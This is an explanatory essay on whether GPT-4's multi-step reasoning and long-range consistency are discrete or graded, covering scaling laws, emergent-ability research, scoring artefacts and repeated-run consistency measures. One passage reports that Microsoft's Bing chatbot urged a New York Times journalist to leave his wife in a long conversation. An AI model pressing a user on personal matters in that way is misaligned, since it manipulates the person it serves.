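# Whether multi-step reasoning and long-range consistency in GPT-4 are discrete or graded capabilities

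## GPT-4 and the claim about its reasoning

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 as the successor to GPT-3 and to GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Early reviewers found it markedly better than its predecessors at reasoning and programming. Many later descriptions go further and credit GPT-4 with abilities that the earlier models lacked entirely, including multi-step reasoning and long-range conceptual consistency. Multi-step reasoning means reaching an answer that depends on several intermediate results, each of which must be right. Long-range conceptual consistency has no standard definition, but it roughly means using a concept, fact or commitment in the same way across distant parts of a text, conversation or task.

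Such descriptions treat the two abilities as discrete, meaning that a system either has them or lacks them, as a pocket calculator either has a square-root function or does not. The abilities may instead be graded, like a person's command of French, and vary continuously with the size of the model and with how difficult or familiar the problem is. Whether GPT-4's reasoning is discrete or graded is an empirical question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what the model is.

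### How GPT-4 works

GPT-4 processes text as tokens, short strings of characters that are often a whole common word and sometimes a fragment of a rare one. Given a sequence of tokens, the network estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It computes these probabilities using a very large number of adjustable values called parameters, which start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During training, a program compares the network's predictions on real text with the tokens that actually followed, then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. OpenAI repeated this over an enormous body of text.

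The usual measure of progress at this stage is the pre-training loss, the average error of the predictions. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came in position i, in view of all the tokens before it. Lower is better. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 (with natural logarithms); at one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

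Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the training takes, and researchers count it in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Larger networks and longer training texts both raise it. Across many models the loss falls with compute along a regular curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

Here C is the compute, a and b are constants fitted to the data, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. If b were 0.05, every tenfold increase in compute would cut the removable part of the loss by about 11 per cent. The curve is regular enough that OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. It shows no sudden change where a model begins to reason, so any claim that a new ability appeared suddenly has to rest on some other measurement.

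That other measurement is nearly always a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers and a scoring rule. A benchmark of school mathematics might contain a thousand word problems and score a model by the share it gets right. The loss and the benchmark score need not move together, because a model's predictions can improve steadily for a long time before it gets its first hard problem fully right.

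After pre-training alone, a language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. OpenAI therefore added a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate or rank sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This process produced the assistant that the public first used in ChatGPT.

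A person writes a prompt, and the model responds to it. The network produces one token, adds it to the text, and runs again on the longer text. This matters for multi-step reasoning because the network performs only a fixed amount of computation per token. For example, if a shop sells three boxes of twelve pencils and five loose ones at 20 cents a pencil, a model that must give the total at once has to work out $8.20 within that fixed computation. If it first writes that three twelves make 36, that five more make 41, and that 41 times 20 cents is $8.20, it can use each written result to compute the next. These written steps are called a chain of thought. An error in an early step, such as a wrong total for the three boxes, carries through to the final answer.

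GPT-4's context window limits its long-range consistency. The window is the largest amount of text, counting both prompt and answer, that the network can take into account at one time. At release it held about 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, and a special version held about 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the next token unless other software puts it back. So a model that contradicts page one of a long manuscript on page two hundred may not have had page one as input. A contradiction bears on the model's ability to use a concept consistently only if the earlier text was still in the window.

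### Where the claim comes from

The strongest form of the claim is that language models passed a threshold somewhere between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On this view, earlier models matched patterns over short distances, and their apparent reasoning failed as soon as one step depended on another. GPT-4, by contrast, is said to carry an argument through many steps and use concepts consistently over long stretches of text, as a competent person can. More scale would make it faster or more knowledgeable, but it would already have these abilities.

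Much of the vocabulary for this question comes from 2022, before GPT-4 was public. *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Stanford HAI, 2022), by Jason Wei of Google Brain and Rishi Bommasani, a doctoral student at Stanford, summarises a paper they wrote with colleagues on emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. The paper gathered published results for models of many sizes. On some tasks, performance grew predictably with scale. On others, including arithmetic, college-level exam questions and identifying the intended meaning of a word, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing up to a certain amount of training compute and then rose, which could not be predicted from the smaller models' results.

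Chain-of-thought prompting elicits multi-step reasoning by getting a model to write out intermediate steps. Wei and Bommasani reported that smaller models did worse on a benchmark of grade-school mathematics with this method than when they gave the answer directly. The order reversed at about 10²² FLOPs of training compute, and larger models did substantially better with the method.

This is real evidence of a change with scale, but it fits the claim about GPT-4 poorly. The reversal appeared in models whose results were already published in September 2022, six months before GPT-4's release. If there is a threshold at 10²² FLOPs, some of GPT-4's predecessors had already passed it. The change was also narrower than the emergence of reasoning in general. Larger models began to benefit from writing out steps, but the smaller models must have solved some of the problems directly, since they did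 worse when they wrote out steps.

The argument is also hard to apply to GPT-4 because OpenAI has never published the model's training compute, number of parameters or architecture. In the technical report, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. The 2022 graphs have training compute on the horizontal axis, so outsiders, who have only estimates, cannot place GPT-4 exactly on them. They also cannot separate the effect of scale from that of better data or more thorough tuning.

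In March 2023, Microsoft researchers who had early access to GPT-4 published a long study of the model. They judged that it could reasonably count as an early and incomplete form of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with the breadth of human intellectual ability. They supported this with a wide range of worked examples, many of which involve reasoning. Because the study examined one model and made only a few comparisons with its immediate predecessors, it can show that GPT-4 is better but not whether the improvement was gradual or sudden. Readers could easily take it as evidence that GPT-4 had passed a threshold. The researchers also used a version that was still in development and differed from the one OpenAI released.

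The same study's findings on consistency fit the claim poorly. When asked to explain its reasoning, GPT-4 often gave explanations that contradicted what it had said before. Similar problems appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was built on an early version of GPT-4 and launched in February 2023. In long conversations it behaved strangely, and it urged a *New York Times* journalist to leave his wife. Microsoft attributed this to the length of the exchanges, which it said had confused the model about which questions it was answering.

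Multi-step reasoning has since become a standard textbook topic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), a book for a graduate course, gives it a chapter of its own, with sections on benchmarks and chain-of-thought prompting. Three chapters later, it gives coherent conversation as one reason a model needs memory. The book also separates the language model from what it calls the harness, the surrounding code that builds prompts, calls tools and tracks the state of a task. If a system keeps to its plan over a long task because the harness feeds the plan back into each prompt, its consistency is at least partly due to the harness.

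The claim about reasoning came with graphs, a proposed threshold and a technical term, but the claim about long-range consistency did not. Stanford HAI's article does not discuss consistency, and the Microsoft study recorded failures of it. Neither work measured both abilities across a series of models and found that they appeared together, as the combined claim requires. That claim seems to combine separate observations, and evidence for one half does not support the other. For example, a model might work through a ten-step proof correctly and still use a word in two senses across a long report.

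### One name, several models

"GPT-4" has never referred to one fixed model. OpenAI offered it through ChatGPT and through its API, the interface that other companies' programs and most researchers' tests use to send prompts to a model. On the API, OpenAI released dated versions, called snapshots, and retired them one by one. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of withdrawals, as it stood in August 2026; the last comes from the November list.

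| Version | API name | Shutdown date given by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4 with the 32,000-token window | gpt-4-32k, in March and June 2023 versions | 6 June 2025 |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, November 2023 | gpt-4-1106-preview | 26 March 2026 in one entry, 23 October 2026 in another |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview, January 2024 | gpt-4-0125-preview | 26 March 2026 |
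| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o, August and November 2024 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06, gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14 January 2027 |

These versions differ substantially. GPT-4 Turbo accepted 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the original standard window, and its training text ran to a later date, so it could have included questions published after the original model's training text ended. GPT-4o was a new model that also handled sound. OpenAI could also change the tuning between snapshots, and a model tuned towards short answers may write out fewer steps and so get fewer long problems right. Because OpenAI does not publish the details of training, outsiders can seldom tell which change caused a difference in scores between two versions.

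The name "gpt-4" also makes it hard to tell which model a paper tested. When a program requested "gpt-4" without specifying a snapshot, OpenAI chose which one to use. On the August 2026 list, that name referred to the June 2023 snapshot, but an April 2023 paper that reports results for "gpt-4" must have used an earlier one. The exact setup is even harder to determine for tests run through the ChatGPT website, where OpenAI adds its own instructions to the user's prompt and can change the model.

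Even a single snapshot can give different answers to the same question. In ordinary use, the software picks each token partly at random, in proportion to the computed probabilities, and one different token early in a chain of thought can change the result. A gap of two or three percentage points between two small tests may therefore be due to chance. A larger gap between the March and June versions may reflect tuning, but it is little evidence of whether an ability is present.

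All these versions are GPT-4-class models, as are other companies' models of similar strength that do not reason at length before answering. Reasoning models came later, and their makers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through long chains of thought before answering. OpenAI's advice to users of the March 2023 snapshot reflects this difference. It recommended switching to GPT-5, or to GPT-4.1 for tasks that need a fast response and no reasoning.

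### The withdrawal of GPT-4

OpenAI replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o in ChatGPT at the end of April 2025. It later withdrew GPT-4o too, but let business, enterprise and education customers keep using it in custom chatbots until 3 April 2026 and planned to retire it fully after that date.

The API versions lasted longer. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down the June 2023 snapshot and GPT-4 Turbo on 23 October. Four days after the deadline, Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era*, a report in the Brazilian technology magazine *BIT*, that the company had switched both off, but noted that some GPT-4 family models remained available. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes either model.

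OpenAI says that a model stops accepting requests through the standard API after it is shut down, although some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity. Nobody outside the company can run a private copy, because OpenAI never released the parameters. Most researchers therefore can't run new tests on the original GPT-4, but they can read the results of the 2023 and 2024 tests and reanalyse whatever answers the original teams saved.

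The original tests of GPT-4 limit how well anyone can now tell whether its reasoning is discrete or graded. Suppose a team in 2023 reported only that GPT-4 got 4 per cent of a set of long problems entirely right. Someone can still count the correct steps in each answer, but only if the team kept the full answers. The probabilities that the model assigned to the right answers would show whether it was nearly right or nowhere close, but these are also lost unless the team recorded them. If the test had only an easy and a hard level, nobody can now add levels in between to find out whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

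If a researcher runs an old test on the recommended replacement, the score is evidence about that 2026 model, not about GPT-4. Batista also warned developers that the substitutes may respond differently and have different limits. The nearest substitutes still on the standard API are the GPT-4o snapshots of August and November 2024, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 14 January 2027.

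## What would make a capability discrete

The word "discrete" covers several different claims about GPT-4's reasoning, so even a complete record of the model's answers could not settle whether that reasoning is discrete. People who use the word may mean that the ability jumps from one model to the next, or that it appears suddenly during training. They may also mean that a single model solves everything up to some level of difficulty and nothing beyond it, or that the network contains a mechanism that other networks lack. A model could be discrete in one of these senses and graded in the others.

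### Four places to look for a break

Most of the published argument is about jumps in scores between models. Researchers test a series of models and plot their scores against size or training compute. If the ability is discrete, small models do no better than guessing, large ones do well, and models in between score like one group or the other. If it is graded, the models in between get intermediate scores.

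Three-digit addition is a common example of an apparent jump in capability. In *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell cite accuracy of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. These scores fit a steep slope as well as a step, because the series has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

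The jump also occurs at different scales in different models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the Stanford HAI article, reports that GPT-3 rose above chance on a set of arithmetic problems at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. On 14 other tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, although LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. If there is a threshold, it depends on the model family and its training as well as on the ability.

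Random variation between training runs can also produce a jump. Training starts from random parameters and takes the data in random order, so two runs with identical settings give different networks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small networks from hundreds of random starts to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the networks fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The share of successful networks rose gradually with size. Researchers usually train one network per size, so they would see a sudden jump if one network fell in the failing cluster and the next larger one fell in the successful cluster. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error, so in this case the scoring method does not fully explain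 the jumps.

This is good evidence that an individual network can be close to all-or-nothing while the odds of success are graded, but it comes from small networks on an artificial task. The same team's result with real language models is less impressive. They took a model with half a billion parameters, randomised its top layers 80 times, and retrained each copy on text that was one-tenth exam questions. Two clusters appeared again, but the copies in the lower one scored near zero because they did not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the all-or-nothing skill was following the answer format.

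A capability could also be discrete in a separate sense, by appearing suddenly during training. Developers save copies of a network as training proceeds, and a discrete ability would be missing from one copy and present in another saved shortly afterwards, while a graded one would improve a little from each copy to the next. We can't infer much about the finished models from either pattern, since a small and a large model might both go through the same sudden change, the large one earlier. Nobody outside OpenAI can check which pattern GPT-4 followed, because the company has not released the parameters from any stage of training.

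Within a single finished model, the break would lie along the scale of difficulty. Sort a set of problems by the number of steps they need. A discrete ability predicts accuracy near 100 per cent up to some length and near zero after it. The simplest graded alternative, which *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) adopts as its null model, is

P(success) = pᵗ

where t is the length of the task, measured by how long it takes people, and p is the model's chance of getting through one unit of length without a fatal mistake. If p is 0.9, the model solves 59 per cent of tasks of length 5, 35 per cent at length 10 and 12 per cent at length 20. The formula is deliberately crude, since many mathematical problems depend more on one good idea than on a long chain without errors.

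For long-range consistency, difficulty is mostly distance, measured within the context window.

If a model has a sharp limit on difficulty, it should also solve an easier version of any problem it can solve. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests this with pairs of questions in which the harder one requires everything the easier one does and something more. In one pair, the easier question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the harder one asks how many windows there are if each bedroom has two. When the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo solved the harder question, it also solved the easier one 96.8 per cent of the time in mathematics and 88.1 per cent in programming. Its average over those two subjects and instruction-following was 92.2 per cent, against 86.8 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. So the limit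 was blurred in both models, but less so in the stronger one. The estimates for individual questions are rough because, to save money on paid models, the team stopped sampling once a minimum batch of answers contained a correct one.

A discrete ability would correspond to an identifiable procedure inside the network, such as one for carrying digits, that smaller models lack. Disabling it would make the model fail at every kind of addition. A graded ability might instead consist of many partial rules that each work for some cases and accumulate as the model improves. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that a network's ability to recognise cats is a property of the whole network rather than of any one neuron or layer. If multi-step reasoning is spread through the network in the same way, researchers may find it hard to tell whether such a procedure exists.

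### Sharpness and unpredictability

Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Their definition combines two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability is sharp if performance stays near chance up to a critical scale and then rises well above it, which they compare to a phase transition such as the freezing of water. It is unpredictable if nobody could have foreseen it by extrapolating from smaller models. Wei and colleagues list multi-step reasoning as an emergent ability, and van Duijn and colleagues still give it as an example in 2026, although they add that other researchers dispute the suddenness.

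Suddenness and unpredictability often occur together, but neither implies the other. Water freezes suddenly, but at a predictable temperature. Abilities in language models may also be both sudden and predictable. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers research on how networks acquire their internal structure, describes the hope of tying each class of ability to a particular value of the pre-training loss. Developers can forecast the loss from a scaling law, so if an ability always appeared suddenly at a known loss, they could predict when it would appear.

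Gradual change can also surprise people. A model's accuracy on some task might rise by three percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute without anyone noticing, because nobody had tested it. People can also extrapolate in the wrong direction. On a counting task, Zhao and colleagues found that average accuracy fell as networks grew within some ranges of size.

Whether a capability is unpredictable depends partly on the forecaster. *Emergence* (2025), which compares uses of the term across the sciences, separates what is impossible to predict in principle from what is only too hard to predict in practice, and notes that surprise is subjective. The failures of prediction for language models seem to be practical. For example, GPT-3 scored no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the architecture or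 training objective might be the cause. PaLM, a larger model without the architectural changes they had proposed, later beat chance. A better forecasting method could have made that result predictable without changing either model's score. People's surprise at GPT-4's abilities in 2023 is therefore weak evidence about whether those abilities are discrete, which depends on the sharpness part of the definition.

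A model's score can rise sharply without any change to the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the addition of large numbers, where models improved suddenly when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as models grew. The new prompt left the parameters unchanged, so the model already had what it needed for the task in some form, and its earlier low score reflected performance more than competence.

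Multi-step reasoning may have a real threshold, and the best reason to expect one is the number of layers in a network, the stages through which it processes each token. Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with a given number of sequential steps may need at least a proportional number of layers. Zhao and colleagues found something like this when they trained networks to add. Networks with a single layer never learned to add numbers longer than those in training, however wide they were, and successful networks appeared abruptly at three layers. But three layers was well below the size at which most of their networks succeeded. A chain of thought also reduces the number of layers needed by spreading the steps over many tokens. A threshold of this kind probably exists, but this evidence gives no particular reason to place it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

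### Whether behaviour is enough

Krakauer and colleagues, of the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for complexity science, argue that no curve of accuracy against scale, however steep, can show that an ability is emergent. In physics and biology, emergence means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a new and much shorter description. For example, a few quantities such as pressure and total mass are enough to predict how water flows through a pipe, without tracking every molecule. Similarly, they argue, to call a language model's ability emergent, researchers should find a compressed mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to millions of separate parameters.

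They list five conditions and hold that the term typically applies when at least some of them are met:

1. **Scaling.** Adding more components of the same kind produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description.
2. **Criticality.** The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation permits a new description.
3. **Compression.** The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
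4. **Novel bases.** It discovers a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, and encodes regularities in them.
5. **Generalisation.** What it has acquired on one task helps it solve different ones.

Only criticality involves an abrupt change, so an ability could arise gradually and still be emergent. An ability could also appear abruptly without being emergent. Their example is a computer program that works only when someone has written its last part, at which point its performance jumps from nothing to complete. They think caution about calling an ability emergent is especially necessary for language models, which take in an enormous amount of structure from human text. A model might do well because training has in effect programmed it case by case.

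Evidence of the required kind is scarce and hard to interpret. Krakauer and colleagues' best-known example is OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. It appeared to form an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it the board. A later study described that representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues consider the evidence that the network relied on the representation to be weak. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), turns the same standard into three checks: whether a simple circuit tracks the ability, whether intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour, and whether the circuit explains the behaviour without the detailed weights. The survey reports that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues'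 catalogue have not been tested by this standard.

Users and evaluators still need to predict a model's behaviour, whatever is going on inside it. A bank that wants a model to check loan documents has to know how often it will fail and on which documents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a system gives the same result when someone repeats a task, withstands small changes to the task, and signals when it is likely to fail. None of these measurements requires examining the network's internals. Krakauer and colleagues could answer that knowing the mechanism would help with prediction too, because it would indicate how a model will behave on problems unlike any in the test.

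Both points seem right, but they concern different questions. The objection shows that a steep curve does not establish a new mechanism. We can still ask whether GPT-4's behaviour has a break in it, and because the model is closed, that is the only version of the question outsiders can investigate.

### Two models that score 50 per cent

An average score can hide whether a model's behaviour is discrete or graded. Two models could both score 50 per cent on a test of 100 problems. One might have an even chance of solving each problem on every attempt. The other might be all-or-nothing, always solving the same 50 problems and never solving the rest.

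After one run, both models have 50 right and 50 wrong, and a list of which problems each one solved does not tell them apart. A researcher who kept that list can distinguish them after a second run, because the all-or-nothing model solves the same 50 problems again, while the coin-flip model solves only about half of those it solved before. After eight runs, the coin-flip model will probably have a mixed record on at least 99 of the 100 problems, since its chance of getting the same result all eight times on a given problem is 1 in 128. Repeated totals alone would hint at the difference, because the coin-flip model's total varies by about five points from run to run, but they would not show which problems a model solves reliably.

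Rabanser and colleagues have a formula that captures the difference:

C = (1/T) · Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

Here T is the number of problems and p̂ₜ is the share of runs in which the model solved problem t. The all-or-nothing model has a C of 1. The coin-flip model has a C near 0 over many runs but about 0.125 over eight, because luck makes some problems look more consistent than they are. The runs have to include the usual randomness, because if the software always picks the most probable token, even the coin-flip model will tend to repeat its answers and look all-or-nothing.

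The all-or-nothing pattern shows that performance is discrete on each individual problem. Whether it is also discrete across problems depends on which 50 the model solves. If they are all the problems with up to six steps, the model has a sharp limit on difficulty. If the solved and unsolved problems both include a mix of long and short ones, the model may have seen some of them in training. The coin-flip pattern means that reliability is graded, but a discrete mechanism could still produce it. For instance, the network might contain one correct procedure and one faulty one, and an early random token determines which it follows. On a true-or-false test, a model with no ability at all would produce the same pattern by guessing.

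Real models fall between these extremes, though some come close to one or the other. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested each of four current models eight times on each of 25 simulated banking assignments that involved exchanges with a colleague.

| Model | Attempts fully successful | Never solved | Solved 1–7 times | Solved all 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.0% | 7 | 16 | 2 |
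| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 6 | 18 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 3 | 22 | 0 |

Claude and Sol have almost the same average, but Sol gave the same result all eight times on 16 of the 25 assignments, while Claude did so on only 9. Grok had mixed results on nearly every assignment. These counts are rough because there were so few assignments, but they show that reasoning models from one generation can differ in how discrete their successes are.

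Comparable evidence for GPT-4-class models is thinner. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) had models serve simulated customers under a company's rules. GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks, and in the retail portion it succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than a quarter. If its ability on each task were all-or-nothing, it would do as well over eight attempts as over one.

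The same method can compare two models. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) tests agents repeatedly under different settings and counts how many tasks they start or stop solving consistently when the settings change. It also compares the number of successes on each task, because those counts would miss a change from two successes in eight to six. If GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were compared this way, a discrete gain would move many problems from zero successes in eight to eight, while a graded gain would shift problems more generally from, say, two or three successes to five or six.

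### The argument for a break

The case that GPT-4 crossed a line between model generations has three premises:

1. Earlier models lack the ability.
2. GPT-4 has it.
3. Nothing lies between lacking it and having it.

A low score is not enough to show that earlier models lack the ability. A model that consistently solves one problem in twenty has the ability to a small degree. To show that GPT-3.5 lacked multi-step reasoning, a researcher would have to find chance-level results over repeated attempts, even with partial credit for correct steps and the best available prompts. The addition example shows how much a prompt can change the result.

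GPT-4 can be said to have the ability only if it repeatedly scores high on problems that were not in its training text, including longer problems and problems with unfamiliar wording. Krakauer and colleagues note that several abilities researchers had called emergent later turned out not to be general or robust.

These two premises could both be true of an entirely graded ability. If having the ability means scoring at least 80 per cent, then a model that scores 70 lacks it and one that scores 90 has it, just as one person is tall and another is not. The argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing lies between lacking the ability and having it. Testing that claim requires models of intermediate strength, problems of intermediate difficulty and repeated attempts at each problem.

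On the harder mathematics questions in Yang and colleagues' pairs, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.6 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo 92.8. Other companies' models scored between these two, with DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model at 66.9, Qwen1.5-72B at 75.7, Llama 3 70B at 80.8 and Qwen Max at 86.8. This is some evidence that the ability has intermediate degrees. It is not conclusive, because the models differ in training as well as strength, and because averages could hide problems that each model either always or never solves. A better test would use models that OpenAI trained in the same way as GPT-4 at a range of smaller sizes. OpenAI trained much smaller models to forecast GPT-4's loss, but it has not released them.

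## Whether the jumps come from the way tests are scored

Most published jumps in language models' abilities are jumps in a score, and most of those scores count an answer as right only if all of it is right. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this scoring can create the jumps. According to the paper, a model's chance of getting each part of an answer right improves smoothly with size, and a sharp rise appears only when researchers mark the whole answer as right or wrong. If so, GPT-4 could score far above GPT-3.5 on long problems after a modest improvement at each step, and the gap would be poor evidence of a new ability.

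### From one token to a whole answer

The argument starts from a scaling law. Suppose that the loss on the tokens of some task falls with the number of parameters N as a power law:

loss(N) = (c/N)^β

Here c and β are positive constants. Undoing the logarithm in the definition of the loss gives the chance of getting a single token right:

p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

If the answer has L tokens, the scoring rule requires all of them, and the model's chance on each is independent of the others, then

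accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L · (c/N)^β)

If a test instead gives partial credit by counting wrong tokens, the expected count is about L · (1 − p(N)), which falls linearly as p(N) rises.

The same arithmetic applies to reasoning if L is the number of steps and p is the probability that a model gets one step right.

| Per-step reliability | 1-step problems right | 5-step problems right | 20-step problems right | Expected wrong steps in 20 |
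|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80% | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

The improvement from the top row to the bottom row is large, cutting the error rate by a factor of 20, but it is continuous. Someone who saw only the 20-step scores might conclude that only the model in the bottom row can reason.

Multi-step tasks are the most prone to apparent jumps because a weak model's score on them is close to zero. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time solves most one-step problems, but if its errors are independent it solves only about 1 per cent of 20-step problems and appears to lack the ability. Small tests make this worse. On a 100-question test, a model with a true accuracy of 1 per cent will score zero about 37 per cent of the time. Researchers also miss the intermediate scores if the next model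 in the series is many times larger.

Adding steps (a larger L in the formula) moves the curve to the right without making it steeper, at least when researchers plot size on a logarithmic axis, as they usually do. A task with twice as many steps needs 2^(1/β) times as many parameters for the same accuracy. Over the range of sizes that researchers test, a short task may show only the top of the curve, while a long task shows the flat bottom and the start of the rise, which looks like an ability suddenly appearing.

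How steeply accuracy rises depends on β. If β is 1, accuracy rises from 10 to 90 per cent as the model grows 22-fold. If β is 0.5, that rise takes nearly 480-fold growth. At 0.05, which is closer to the exponents measured for overall pre-training loss, it would take growth by a factor of about 10²⁷, which would not look like a jump. For the argument to work, the loss on the task's own tokens therefore has to fall much faster than the average loss over all text. This is plausible, because most text has nothing to do with arithmetic, but a regular overall curve does not guarantee a regular curve for one task. Schaeffer and colleagues offer the power law only as an illustration and do not require that exact form.

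Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation, because the model has only one choice to get right. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.49. It scores nothing, while a slightly larger model that gives the right answer 0.51 gets full marks. If many questions were this close at the same model size, the total score would jump. The Brier score changes more gradually. For a two-option question, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so here it improves only from 0.26 to 0.24.

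### What the independence assumption costs

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to be correct and that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false for language models, because some tokens are harder than others and errors depend on one another. They keep the assumptions because the resulting curves resemble the published jumps.

Variation between problems can make the prediction badly wrong. Suppose a model's per-step reliability is 1.00 on half of the problems and 0.80 on the rest, for an average of 0.90. It will get about 51 per cent of 20-step problems entirely right, whereas the formula applied to the average predicts 12 per cent. A researcher who estimated per-step reliability from the model's exact-match score would therefore overestimate it.

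Errors in a chain of thought also carry forward. This doesn't change an exact-match score, because the first error already makes the answer wrong, but it lowers a score that counts correct steps. If the first mistake ruined every later step, the four models in the table would get about 4, 8, 12 and 18 steps right out of 20, instead of the 16, 18, 19 and 19.8 expected if errors were independent. Partial credit would still rise gradually, but from a much lower start. A model that corrects its own mistakes would score higher than the formula predicts.

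The formula therefore shows that a smooth improvement is enough to produce a jump, but not that any particular jump arose that way. It is also a poor way to convert one kind of score into another. But it does give a testable prediction that each extra step should multiply accuracy by roughly the same factor. Testing this on GPT-4 requires measuring how its accuracy declines as problems get larger.

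### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the idea on GPT-3, because outsiders could query it. They listed four available sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They did not test GPT-4. They asked the GPT-3 models to multiply two two-digit numbers and to add two four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

Under exact-match scoring, accuracy showed the familiar sharp rise with model size when the answer had four or five digits. The team then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. The team also generated many more test problems to detect very low accuracies. Even under exact-match scoring, every model did better than chance, and accuracy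 fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

The larger test contradicts the claim that the small models had no ability at all, but it shows only that they beat chance. A random four-digit number is the right answer about once in 9,000 tries, so a model can do much better than chance and still be useless for arithmetic.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a doubtful measure of skill at addition. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 is only one substitution away, although it is wrong by 7,000. Edit distance therefore doesn't measure how close an answer is in value, but the scoring explanation doesn't need it to. A model that gets three of the four columns right has carried out most of the procedure, and a per-step measure should reflect that. The more serious worry is that a model can get some digits right without the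 procedure. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model could learn it separately. Edit distance might then improve smoothly as the model learned more shortcuts, and a real change in method could come later.

Berti and colleagues also dispute that the curves are smooth. Some of the edit-distance results are irregular, and the graphs from the larger test use a logarithmic scale for accuracy, on which a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 looks modest. The results were compared with the formula only by eye, without error bounds or a statistical test. As with the three-digit addition scores, the series has no model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, where much of the rise occurs. The experiment does confirm the narrower claim that the same answers can look more or less abrupt depending on the scoring.

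### Jumps across many tasks

For a broader test, Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If the abilities themselves were emergent, they reasoned, a jump on a given task should appear under any reasonable metric. If scoring is responsible, jumps should cluster under particular metrics. They looked for jumps with an existing formula, the emergence score, which compares the overall change across a series of models with the typical change between neighbouring sizes:

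emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared differences between neighbouring sizes)

The emergence score is positive if the model with the best result is larger than the model with the worst. Possible emergence appeared under at most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics.

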